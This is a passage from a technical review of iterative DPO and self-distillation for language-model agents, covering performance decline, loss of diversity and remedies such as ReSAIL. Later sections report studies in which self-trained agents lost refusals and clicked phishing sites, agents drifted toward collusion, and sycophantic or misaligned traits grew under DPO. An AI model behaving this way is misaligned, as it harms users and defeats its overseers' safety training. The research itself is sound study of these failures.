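In ALFWorld, ETO gets a pair from a task only if the agent fails it, so there are fewer pairs as the agent improves. The table shows a hypothetical case with 1,000 training tasks, where the expert solves every task and the agent attempts each one once. The agent's success rate is 60% before the first round, 70% before the second and 78% before the third. The number of updates is based on ETO's batches of 32 pairs and three passes over the data.

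| Success rate before the round | Pairs | Updates | Solved tasks the agent can lose before its score falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | about 38 | 33% |
| 70% | 300 | about 28 | 21% |
| 78% | 220 | about 21 | 14% |

In the third round, the agent has 45% fewer pairs than in the first, which should make the gain smaller but not cause a loss. In this example, 700 pairs raised the success rate by 18 points over two rounds. At the same rate, the next 220 would add about 6 points.

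The score falls only if the agent starts failing tasks it used to solve. This can happen in ETO because a solved task gives no training pair and ETO's rounds include no supervised loss, so nothing in the loss directly preserves the agent's behaviour on solved tasks. An update that fixes one task can change behaviour on another.

The last column of the table shows why this risk grows, assuming each round fixes half of the failed tasks. At 60% success, a round fixes 200 tasks, so the agent can lose a third of the 600 it had already solved without its score falling. At 78%, a round fixes only 110 tasks, and the score falls if the agent loses more than 14% of the 780 it had solved. The lost tasks supply training pairs, but only in the next round.

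The published numbers only partly fit this explanation. Song and colleagues don't report the number of pairs, but if the cloned agent did as well on ALFWorld's training tasks as on the seen test tasks, it produced about 1,330 in round 1, and its successor produced about 1,040 in round 2. A drop of about a fifth doesn't easily explain why a gain of 8.6 points became a loss. The true numbers are probably lower, since the agent had trained on demonstrations of the training tasks.

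The explanation fits WebShop less well, because scores stopped rising there too even though the supply of pairs can't have shrunk much. An imperfect purchase in WebShop still usually gives a pair, and two rounds raised the share of perfect purchases on the test tasks by only 4.5 points.

ProD comes close to directly testing whether the number of pairs explains the decline, because every problem gives a pair in every round. Its gains still shrank from 3.1 points to 2.6 and then 0.9, before a loss of 1.1. So the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation, although the agent may learn less from each pair as its attempts come to resemble the teacher's.

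Ahuja and colleagues interpret the decline in their results as "saturation rather than instability". They suggest that the model had learned the most common ways to improve a proof, which left later rounds with narrower and noisier examples. But between rounds 3 and 4 of the modularity training, the share of test theorems for which the model found a valid and better proof fell from 11.8% to 6.5%. Saturation alone would explain a plateau, but not this loss of ability.

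Nobody seems to have tested the shrinking-supply explanation by replenishing the supply, for example by letting the agent try each task more often in later rounds. Cho and colleagues sampled 20 hints per problem in each round after the first, and their scores peaked later than ETO's. That fits the explanation, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

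### Are win-or-lose rewards too coarse?

ETO's performance declined soonest in ALFWorld, and Song and colleagues suggest that the environment's win-or-lose rewards made repeated training less useful there. They didn't test the idea. A simple test would be to rerun ETO in WebShop with every reward below 1 set to 0.

IPR's results count against the idea. With the same rewards, IPR improved for three rounds on unseen ALFWorld tasks, and after five rounds it was still 4.2 points above its cloned agent. This isn't a clean test, because IPR also has the supervised loss, and its step values are averages that can be 0.2 or 0.6 even in ALFWorld.

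Cho and colleagues used only binary rewards and still saw improvement until round 5. Online methods such as GiGPO also reach success rates above 90% in ALFWorld using outcome rewards. Both make several attempts at each task, which may explain their results. ETO would treat a single failure the same way whether the agent usually solves the task or almost never does, while several attempts would show the difference. The problem in ALFWorld may therefore be the combination of binary rewards with a single attempt per task.

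### Do the changes add up across rounds?

Performance may also fall because resetting the reference model lets the agent move further from the cloned agent in every round, a possibility Song and colleagues don't discuss.

Some researchers have tested this cause by changing the training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) ran repeated DPO on a chat model and measured how often its answers beat those of GPT-4.1-nano, with a correction for length. With the ordinary procedure, the win rate fell from 28.7% after round 2 to 23.4% after round 3. When the reference model was an average of the models from earlier rounds, the win rate reached 31.6% in round 3, and a weighted average raised it to 38.8%. The choice of reference model therefore determined whether the win rate rose or fell in round 3. These tests did not involve agents, so they don't show whether such remedies would help them.

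*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) varied the starting weights instead, and measured character traits rather than task scores. When each cycle of DPO continued from the previous cycle's weights, the traits grew stronger with each cycle in many settings, sometimes to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, they grew in only one configuration and stopped growing after the second cycle. ETO continues from the previous weights, so small unwanted changes could build up in the same way.

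The ALFWorld results complicate this account. Song and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.5 there, compared with 0.1 in the other two environments, which should have kept the agent closer to its reference model. Performance still declined soonest in ALFWorld. Either accumulated change wasn't the main problem there, or $\beta$ did little to limit it. The second explanation is quite possible, since $\beta$ sets no fixed limit on how far the agent can move from its reference model with ETO's labels.

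### Could the peaks be noise?

The test sets are small enough that some of the peaks may be noise. If rewards in WebShop have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 200 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, and IPR's drop from 71.3 to 68.1 is only about one and a half times that. In ALFWorld, its drop from 74.7 to 71.4 is about four tasks out of 134. (Neither 73.5% nor 71.4% matches a whole number of tasks out of 134, so these scores may be averages over several runs, or the table may contain an error.) ProD's final drop is about 8 problems out of 770, less than one standard error.

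Even if an agent's true ability had levelled off, its measured scores would still vary from round to round. Unless the highest score came in the last round, the curve would look like a peak followed by a decline.

For debate, Samanta and colleagues report 24 accuracy curves, one for each combination of four models, two datasets and three ways of measuring accuracy. Between rounds 2 and 3, 14 curves rose and 10 fell. They also trained each model for a single round of DPO with three random seeds. When the model answered alone, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 points, and most of the changes in that measure between rounds 2 and 3 were no larger.

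Noise is a less convincing explanation for IPR, because its scores fell between rounds 4 and 5 in all three environments, by 3.2, 3.4 and 2.1 points. If rises and falls were equally likely, all three scores would fall by chance one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a real decline, but stronger than any one curve provides.

ETO's decline in ALFWorld is the hardest to dismiss. It fell below the cloned agent after round 2, so it must have lost more than 12 of the 140 seen tasks or more than 7 of the 134 unseen ones, depending on which set the curve uses. Its low score in round 3 is weaker evidence than it seems, because that round started from round 2's weights and a single unlucky training run could have lowered both scores. Only repeating the whole sequence with other random seeds would show whether the second round reliably makes the agent worse.

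### An experiment to separate overfitting from noise

WebShop would suit such an experiment because it has 12,087 requests, of which ETO used only 2,138. Starting from the same cloned agent, researchers could run six rounds of ETO with each of five random seeds. They would complete all six rounds regardless of the scores. After each round, they would score the agent on its training tasks and on 2,000 unused requests. Testing on 2,000 requests would reduce the standard error from 2.1 points to about 0.7.

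| Reward on training tasks | Reward on unused requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | Falls from about the same round with every seed | Overfitting |
| Levels off | Peaks in different rounds with different seeds, and the average stays flat | Noise around a plateau |
| Falls | Falls | Training is damaging the agent more generally |

If the agents do overfit, a second comparison could show whether repeated tasks are the cause. The researchers would divide the 1,938 training tasks into three groups of 646. Some agents would explore the same group in all three rounds, while others would get a new group each round. Every agent would train on the same number of pairs per round, so the shrinking supply of pairs could not explain a decline. If only the agents with repeated tasks got worse, the obvious remedy would be to use more varied tasks.

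A further set of runs could collect data with the latest agent as usual but restart training from the cloned agent's weights in every round, as in one arm of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. If those agents kept their scores while agents trained the usual way got worse, changes that build up in the weights would be causing the decline. If both got worse together, the data collected in later rounds would more likely be the cause.

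## What else changes in the agent over the rounds?

Repeated training can also cause drift, an unintended change in behaviour. A test score won't reveal drift in behaviour that the test doesn't check. Drift can affect an agent's abilities, such as coping with unfamiliar problems, and its values, such as whether it refuses harmful requests. Few researchers have looked for drift in agents trained with repeated DPO, so much of the evidence comes from chat models and online reinforcement learning.

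### Does the model learn to solve new problems?

*Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B over several rounds. These models weren't agents, since they answered each question in one go. The outside reward was whether the final answer was correct. The first round was SFT on the training set's solutions. In each later round, the model answered every training problem 50 times. Iterative SFT then trained it on the correct answers, iterative DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, and a third method alternated between SFT and DPO.

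All three methods raised accuracy, but it levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Mistral-7B scored 61.8% after the first round. Its best score in later rounds was 68.9% with iterative SFT, 71.0% with iterative DPO and 72.8% with the alternating method.

To see whether Mistral-7B had learned to solve harder problems, Wu and colleagues collected the test problems that a later version solved and the first-round version didn't when both always chose the most likely next token. The first-round version then retried these problems with random sampling, up to 64 times each, and solved nearly all of them at least once. Wu and colleagues conclude that the rounds mostly taught the model to pick correct answers it could already produce.

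This test is easier to pass than it sounds. One of the four datasets, CommonsenseQA, has five options per question, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 97% of the time. The mathematics and programming problems are better evidence because they are harder to guess, though a model can still reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

The conclusion fits the formula for ideal repetition, which only reweights what the model already does. It also fits the results on which method worked best. In the eight combinations of model and dataset where more than half of the first-round model's sampled answers were correct, iterative DPO or the alternating method worked best. In three of the other four, iterative SFT did. DPO seems to work well when the model already produces good answers often, which would also explain why ETO without demonstrations failed in WebShop until RFT had first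 trained the agent.

### Do the answers become less varied?

Wu and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each test problem from Mistral-7B after each round and measured variety separately among the correct and incorrect answers. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, compared the answers' meanings with a sentence-embedding model and, for mathematics, calculated the share of equations that were unique. All three measures fell over the rounds with every method. Answers from iterative DPO stayed slightly more varied in meaning than those from iterative SFT.

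A model that stops giving wrong answers will vary less overall, so it is useful to look at correct and incorrect answers separately. If repeated training worked ideally, with rewards of 1 and 0, the probability of every correct answer to a problem would grow by the same factor. The proportions among correct answers would stay the same, as would those among incorrect answers, so variety within each group should barely change. The loss of variety that Wu and colleagues measured therefore comes from the ways real training differs from this ideal.

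As the model becomes more accurate, the equation measure makes its correct answers look less varied, because there are more of them per problem and a larger group contains more repeats. The same bias should make the shrinking group of incorrect answers look more varied, but its variety fell too.

Losing variety would also weaken an agent's next round of exploration. If the agent always types the same search and opens the same product, extra attempts at a task add little information, and methods that compare attempts have no differences to use.

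### Does the improvement carry over to other problems?

Wu and colleagues also took the Mistral-7B models trained on GSM8K and tested them on the algebra problems in MATH, a harder dataset with five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating method made accuracy on these problems worse over the rounds, while iterative DPO improved it. They measured the gap between easy and hard problems as

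$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{accuracy at level 1} - \text{accuracy at level 5}}{\text{accuracy at level 1}}.$$

The gap widened with all three methods. Wu and colleagues interpret this as DPO improving accuracy on simple problems at the expense of complex ones, but the gap can widen even when the model improves at both. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 70% at level 1 and from 12% to 13% at level 5, the gap would grow from 0.80 to 0.81.

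Wu and colleagues explain why iterative DPO transferred better by citing earlier work that found the same advantage. A plausible reason is the difference between the two losses. SFT raises the probability of everything in a correct answer, including the layout and phrasing that suit GSM8K. DPO trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same model, which share most of that style, so its effects on style partly cancel and more of the training goes toward what distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

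Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, where RFT helped less on unseen tasks than on seen ones, while ETO helped more on the unseen tasks. But those unseen tasks are much closer to the training tasks than algebra is to word problems, and ETO's winning trajectories are mostly demonstrations rather than the agent's own work. The agent results therefore support the general advantage of preference training but don't confirm this explanation for it.

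### Do answers get longer?

Repeated DPO tends to make chat models' answers longer. Judges often prefer the longer of two answers, so the model learns to write longer answers as well as better ones, and the next round starts from answers that are already longer.

A length penalty can counter this. Suppose we subtract $\alpha |e|$ from the reward in the original objective, where $|e|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The DPO derivation then goes through as before and gives

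$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \Delta + \alpha(|e_w| - |e_l|)\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap in nats between the winner's and loser's log ratios. If the winner is longer, the loss treats part of the preference as already explained by length and pushes less. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a winner that is 100 tokens longer, the weight on the gradient starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, it starts at 0.73.

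*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model over repeated rounds with a length penalty, using a separate reward model to pick the preferred answers. The model had a length-corrected win rate of 50.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about the same as GPT-4, without giving substantially longer answers. GPT-4 was also the judge, so the result doesn't show whether people would agree.

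An environment such as WebShop scores only the purchase, so it creates no such preference for length. In online training, agents' reasoning has tended to get shorter.

### Repetitive reasoning in agents

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents with online reinforcement learning, using rewards from the environment to update their weights. They used a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for three simple environments: a gambling task called Bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter version in WebShop. Each batch had 16 attempts at each of eight starting situations.

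In Bandit and Sokoban, scores rose at first and then collapsed. Early in training, the Bandit agent reasoned in varied ways about what the options' names might mean and how much reward each might give. Later it repeated the same phrasing almost every time. Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap". They think training strengthened whichever pattern of reasoning happened to earn a reward early on, and that this made the agent explore less.

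The spread of rewards among attempts from the same start can narrow before the agent's performance collapses. In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, the spread was lowest around step 70, before the reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, both fell around step 10, so the spread was no use as an early warning. A narrow spread can also mean that nearly every attempt succeeds, and the FrozenLake agent was close to its best when its spread dropped. Sudden spikes in the size of the gradient were a clearer sign of trouble, but they usually came too late for the run to recover.

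The remedy was to train only on the starting situations where rewards varied most. In FrozenLake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of situations delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented it within the run. This filtering helped GRPO less.

The Echo Trap didn't appear in WebShop, the environment that RAGEN shares with ETO. Agents there improved without collapsing under either PPO or GRPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge of language and its high initial rewards helped. The WebShop model was also six times as large, so the difference may not come from the environment.

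### Reasoning that ignores the task

An agent can also become repetitive in that its reasoning no longer depends on the situation it faces. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) call this template collapse in *RAGEN-2*. Ordinary measures of variety don't detect it because the agent still phrases its reasoning in many ways.

Let $X$ be everything the agent has read before a turn and $Z$ the reasoning it then writes. The total variety of its reasoning splits into two parts:

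$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

The entropy $H(Z \mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning varies within one situation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about which situation the agent was in. Suppose an agent faces four equally common tasks and has eight equally likely lines of reasoning for each.

| | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own eight lines | 3 bits | 2 bits | 5 bits |
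| All tasks share the same eight lines | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

A developer who tracked only the first column would see no difference between these agents, although the second agent's reasoning is useless for telling the tasks apart.

Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from each training batch. They calculate how likely the model is to write each piece of reasoning in response to every prompt in the batch, then check whether the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, the true prompt would come out highest only 1.6% of the time if the reasoning had fully collapsed.

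They updated the weights of Qwen2.5-3B and other models for up to 400 iterations, using outside rewards from seven environments ranging from puzzles to web shopping. In the unfiltered runs they plot, mutual information declined well before task performance, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the mutual information measure had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

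*RAGEN-2* traces the collapse to tasks on which every attempt earns a similar reward. For a given prompt $x$, the part of the gradient that comes from rewards satisfies

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le C \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid X = x)},$$

where $C$ is a constant. If all attempts score the same, this part is zero. But PPO and GRPO often include separate terms that keep the agent near its reference model and keep its output varied, and these push equally hard on every prompt. On uninformative prompts they are the only thing pushing, and they have no reason to preserve differences between tasks.

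The proposed remedy ranks prompts by the variance of their rewards and keeps the top ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance. The table shows one test in Sokoban, alongside an alternative that keeps every prompt but trains only on the best and worst attempts at each.

| Training | Success rate | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Keep prompts with high reward variance | 23.6% | 1.80 |
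| Keep each prompt's best and worst attempts | 16.8% | 0.20 |

Filtering prompts improved both the success rate and the mutual-information score. The alternative also raised the success rate, but its mutual-information score fell to a quarter of the unfiltered agent's, so task-dependent reasoning can't be the only cause of success. In another test, the researchers ranked the prompts by reward variance and trained a separate agent on each quarter. The agents trained on the two higher-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. This supports the link between reward variance and learning. With GRPO in FrozenLake, however, filtering lowered the best success rate by 3 points, probably because slippery ice makes rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices.

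Reasoning also got shorter in all eight training runs for which Wang and colleagues plot its length. They regard this as a symptom of template collapse, but one of those runs was Sokoban with the filter that is supposed to prevent collapse. Reasoning may have become shorter partly because the agent learned to leave out what it doesn't need.

This mechanism shouldn't operate in the same way in ETO, where a tied attempt gives no gradient. The restraint towards the reference model is part of the loss for each pair, so it can't keep changing the agent once the reward signal has gone. ETO agents could still drift into templates for other reasons. The mutual-information measure would be an easy way to check, since it needs only the attempts that ETO already collects.

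### Do character traits grow stronger?

Changes in values are harder to measure because no environment scores them. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* gave models a trait and then trained them repeatedly on their own outputs. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) The experiments updated the models' weights, but they used chat models and plain text generators, not agents, and included no outside reward.

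The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's share price, and a form of misalignment that shows up as reckless financial advice. A model with the luck trait might answer a question about time management by promising that a golden thread will guide the user. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100, based on answers to 12 everyday questions. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the seeded model's.

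In the supervised experiments, each cycle normally trained a fresh copy of the initial model on text from the previous cycle's model. Most traits held steady or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing. Growth depended on small details. The lucky trait grew when the researchers seeded it with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it dropped to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. When models wrote free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials (4.4%).

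The researchers also used new random seeds to rerun some of the chat experiments in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that also retrained the seeded model. The second figure probably understates how often traits grow. For hopelessness, two extra training examples could turn a barely visible trait into a strong one, so many of the retrained models may never have acquired the trait. With the original seeded model, hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 reruns.

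With DPO, by contrast, growth was reliable, but its size depended on the trait. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to prefer the previous cycle's answers to the initial model's. Each cycle continued from the last one's weights and reset the reference model, which loosens the restraint as it does in ETO. Luck and bliss grew strongly across a wide range of settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew.

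The growth mostly disappeared when every cycle restarted from the initial model, except with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle. But carrying the weights over isn't enough by itself, because the researchers also did this in the document experiments with the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct and found no amplification.

The difference may come from the training losses. Supervised training teaches the new model to imitate the old one, and an imperfect copy tends to lose some of the trait. The DPO pairs train the model to be more like its latest version and less like the original, which pushes it further in whatever ways the two already differ.

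Strong growth often damaged the text. One lucky model trained with supervised fine-tuning ended up writing almost nothing but emojis. DPO models usually stayed coherent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, though in a representative bliss run the sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle. DPO is more worrying because a model can change a lot and still seem to work normally.

ETO also starts each round from the previous round's weights, but its winning trajectories are mostly the same demonstrations every time. As the agent's own trajectories become more like these demonstrations, the difference in style between the winning and losing trajectories in a pair should shrink, whereas in the trait experiments it grew. Training also should not consistently strengthen or weaken a trait that appears equally often in successes and failures. ETO could still strengthen a trait that helps the agent earn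 rewards or one that is common in the demonstrations.

### Does self-training make agents less safe?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models whose developers had already updated their weights through self-training. They used the published models from three projects:

- **Absolute Zero** trains a model to invent coding problems and solve them. Running the code checks the solutions, which provides an outside reward. The models aren't agents in the sense used here.
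- **AgentGen** trains an agent on planning tasks in environments that a language model has generated.
- **SEAgent** trains an agent that operates a computer. A second component sets it increasingly difficult tasks, and training concentrates on the steps that caused failures.

Shao and colleagues compared each model before and after self-training. They gave the Absolute Zero models harmful requests from several benchmarks, including the 400 in HarmBench, and gave the AgentGen model 2,000 test cases designed for agents. All of these models became less safe. SEAgent also became less safe in most categories of a computer-use benchmark. After self-training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

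To see how the decline developed, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero themselves on two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downward throughout, with no sudden drop. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one evolved model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, or 13 more safe responses out of 400, but this was still below its starting level.

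The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, but Shao and colleagues cite earlier work by other researchers showing that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Their comparison doesn't show whether the loop does more damage than ordinary fine-tuning would, because it includes no model given the same amount of training on harmless data from another source.

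Another possible explanation for the Absolute Zero results is that self-training made the models better at following instructions. The starting models had been through pretraining but not the further training that turns a model into a careful chat assistant. HarmBench counts a response as safe if it doesn't carry out the harmful request, so a confused answer can pass, and a model's safe rate may fall once it understands the request. That wouldn't explain the results for SEAgent, which refused some of the instructions before self-training and obeyed them afterwards.

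### Agents that change without further training

Behaviour can also drift when the weights stay fixed. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, trained agents to behave in a certain way, then froze their weights and let them act for several rounds. Only the prompt changed, which held a growing record of past decisions and rewards.

In the first experiment, agents lost 0.2 units for solving a mathematics problem directly and 0.7 for using a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Using the tool on a hard problem therefore increases the expected net reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Han and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B with DPO and GRPO to use the tool, gave them experience on easy problems, then tested them on hard ones.

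| Model | Tool use at start | Tool use after round 1 | Tool use after round 5 | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.8% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 52.9% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 52.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 52.9% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

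All four models ended up using the tool less, and the two trained to use it lost the most accuracy. Han and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy partly to the drop in tool use, but the DPO model's accuracy fell 9.5 points after the first round, when its tool use had hardly changed. The extra history in the prompt may have disrupted its reasoning in some other way. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 157 problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

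A second experiment put eight copies of Qwen3-8B in a game where each could choose to collude. Colluding paid off only if the number of agents doing it reached a threshold. With a threshold of four, training against collusion reduced the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% with DPO and to 35.7% with GRPO. Over three rounds, collusion spread when the threshold was two or four, because the agents saw it succeed. When the threshold was six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion became rarer, often almost disappearing. Whether experience weakened or reinforced the effect of training therefore depended on which behaviour the game rewarded.

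In a third experiment, two groups bargained over a number, one trying to raise it and the other to lower it. Over six rounds, agents trained with DPO rarely departed from their assigned side, while GPT-4.1-mini and the untrained Qwen3-4B did so increasingly often. Han and colleagues conclude that current training methods provide only limited protection, but DPO worked well in this experiment.

### Do these findings conflict?

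One paper finds that traits mostly persist or fade, another finds that safety steadily declines, and a third finds that experience replaces trained behaviour. These findings appear to conflict mostly because the researchers changed and measured different things.

| Study | What changed between rounds | System | Outside reward | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* | Weights | Chat models and text generators | None | Whether a seeded trait grew |
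| Shao and colleagues | Weights | A coding model and two agents | Yes, for Absolute Zero: whether the code ran correctly | Whether existing safe behaviour survived |
| Han and colleagues | The prompt only | Agents | Yes, set by the experimenters | Whether trained behaviour survived contrary rewards |

The findings that traits usually don't grow and that safety usually declines are compatible, and both may describe what happens to behaviour that the training doesn't maintain. Refusing harmful requests is also a trait that developers train into a model. In the supervised experiments, a seeded trait often faded even though the training data came from a model that had it. Refusal has even less support in Absolute Zero, where the training data consists of coding problems that give a model little occasion to refuse anything.

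Han and colleagues' results are weak evidence about the effects of weight updates, because a developer could undo the whole change in their agents by clearing the prompt. But the results show that agents respond quickly when rewards favour behaviour that earlier training discouraged. Training in rounds could make such a response permanent, because the agent is next trained on its own attempts.

None of these experiments tracked an agent's values over repeated rounds of DPO on environment rewards. There is reason to expect ETO to make a model refuse less often. Its main base model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, had safety training, but WebShop has no requests that the model should refuse. Razin and colleagues also found that a single run of DPO could cut a chat model's refusal rate by more than half, even though the preferred answers were refusals.

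Researchers could check this by giving the ETO agent the same set of harmful requests after every round, including shopping requests that the original chat model refuses. They would also test a second agent, trained with the same number of updates on demonstrations alone. If refusals fell at the same rate in both agents, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to explain the decline. If they fell further in the ETO agent, training on its own exploration or the preference loss would be adding to the decline, and a third agent trained with RFT could help show which.

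## What keeps repeated training from degrading the agent?

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but few have tested one by running the same training loop with and without it over several rounds. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) reports the clearest such experiment. It uses distillation rather than preference training, so the agent learns to match a teacher's token probabilities.

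### A teacher made from the agent itself

In self-distillation with privileged information, the teacher and the student are the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains extra information, in this case a short summary the model itself wrote of a finished attempt at the task. After a failed attempt, the summary includes a diagnosis, the useful evidence, a corrected plan and things to avoid. Qwen3-4B solved 49.2% of unseen ALFWorld tasks with summaries in its prompt and 39.6% without them. The goal of training is for the model to act without the summary as it would with it.

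Write $h$ for the history so far, $c$ for the summary and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the start of the round. The student writes a response to $h$, and at each token training reduces

$$\ell_{\text{dist}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h, c)\big).$$

At the end of the round, the student collects new attempts, summarises them and becomes the next teacher.

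Jin and colleagues tested two existing methods of this type. In OEL, the student generates new responses at every update. In SDPO, which they adapted to recorded attempts, the model from the start of the round generates the responses once. Each ALFWorld round had 960 new attempts and 30 updates. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B on 128 unseen tasks, using the final model from each round. The untrained agent scored 57.0%.

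| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |

After three rounds, OEL had left the agent 15.6 points worse than before any training. With ReSAIL, the agent was still improving.

### Why the teacher gets weaker

The loss trains the model only on prompts without the summary, but the next round depends on how the model acts with the summary. The same weights determine both behaviours, so training on one can change the other, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

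To see how the teacher changed, Jin and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-4B write one summary for each unseen task, then tested later models with and without those summaries. They trained the models in this table with the first two parts of ReSAIL but not the third, which protects the teacher.

| Success rate | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without summaries | 39.6 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
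| With summaries | 49.2 | 61.5 | 52.6 | 44.8 |

At first, the summaries raised the model's score by 9.6 points. After round 2 they lowered it by 6.3 points, so in round 3 the student was learning from a teacher that did worse than it did. The student's score then fell by 13.3 points. The summaries used in training were newer than the ones in this test, so the match isn't exact, but the pattern fits the explanation.

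### The three parts of ReSAIL

The first part selects steps by how much the summary changes the teacher's predictions, which ReSAIL measures at each step using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. In ALFWorld, it distils only the top 5% of steps, or about 32 of the 640 steps in a batch of 32 attempts with about 20 steps each.

The second part balances the loss across attempts. ReSAIL first averages the loss within each attempt, so an attempt with ten selected steps does not count ten times as much as an attempt with one.

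The third part, retention, adds a penalty for changing how the model acts with the summary:

$$\ell_{\text{ret}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid h, c)\big).$$

This is zero at the start of a round, when student and teacher are identical, and grows only if distillation changes behaviour that the next teacher will need. It covers all steps, including those that selection dropped.

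Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately with OEL and Qwen3-4B on the unseen tasks.

| Parts in use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (OEL) | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Selection | 61.5 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Balancing | 51.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Retention | 49.0 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Selection and balancing | 60.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
| All three | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Selection alone scored highest after the first round and lowest after the third. Adding retention to the other two parts lowered the first-round score by about 3 points, so someone who stopped after one round would have chosen selection alone and dropped retention. The choice of steps still matters. With the other two parts in place, distilling the top 5% of steps gave 57.3% after one round, compared with 45.8% for a random 5%.

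In one control, Jin and colleagues replaced retention with an ordinary penalty, which keeps the student close to the round's starting model when neither has the summary. The third-round score was 65.9%, close to the 67.2% with retention and far above the 45.6% with no penalty. So most of the protection came from limiting how far the model moved in each round, whichever prompt the penalty used. The teacher scored higher with retention (70.3%) than with the ordinary penalty (62.2%), which might matter in a fourth or fifth round.

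Jin and colleagues report a spread of 1.2 to 5.5 points for the Qwen3-8B OEL results above, based on running each trained model only three times with different random sampling. This doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training. The pattern did recur across two model sizes and three test sets, including one in TextCraft. Without ReSAIL, OEL ended below its first-round score in all six cases and SDPO in five, while with ReSAIL neither method's average fell from one round to the next. A gap of 37 points in the third round is also hard to attribute to luck.

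For Qwen3-4B, the full method increased the compute used by the first round's training loop from 4.33 to 5.32 GPU-hours. Selection alone reduced it from 4.33 to 4.08, because the student trains on fewer steps.

### Why OEL improved in its own paper

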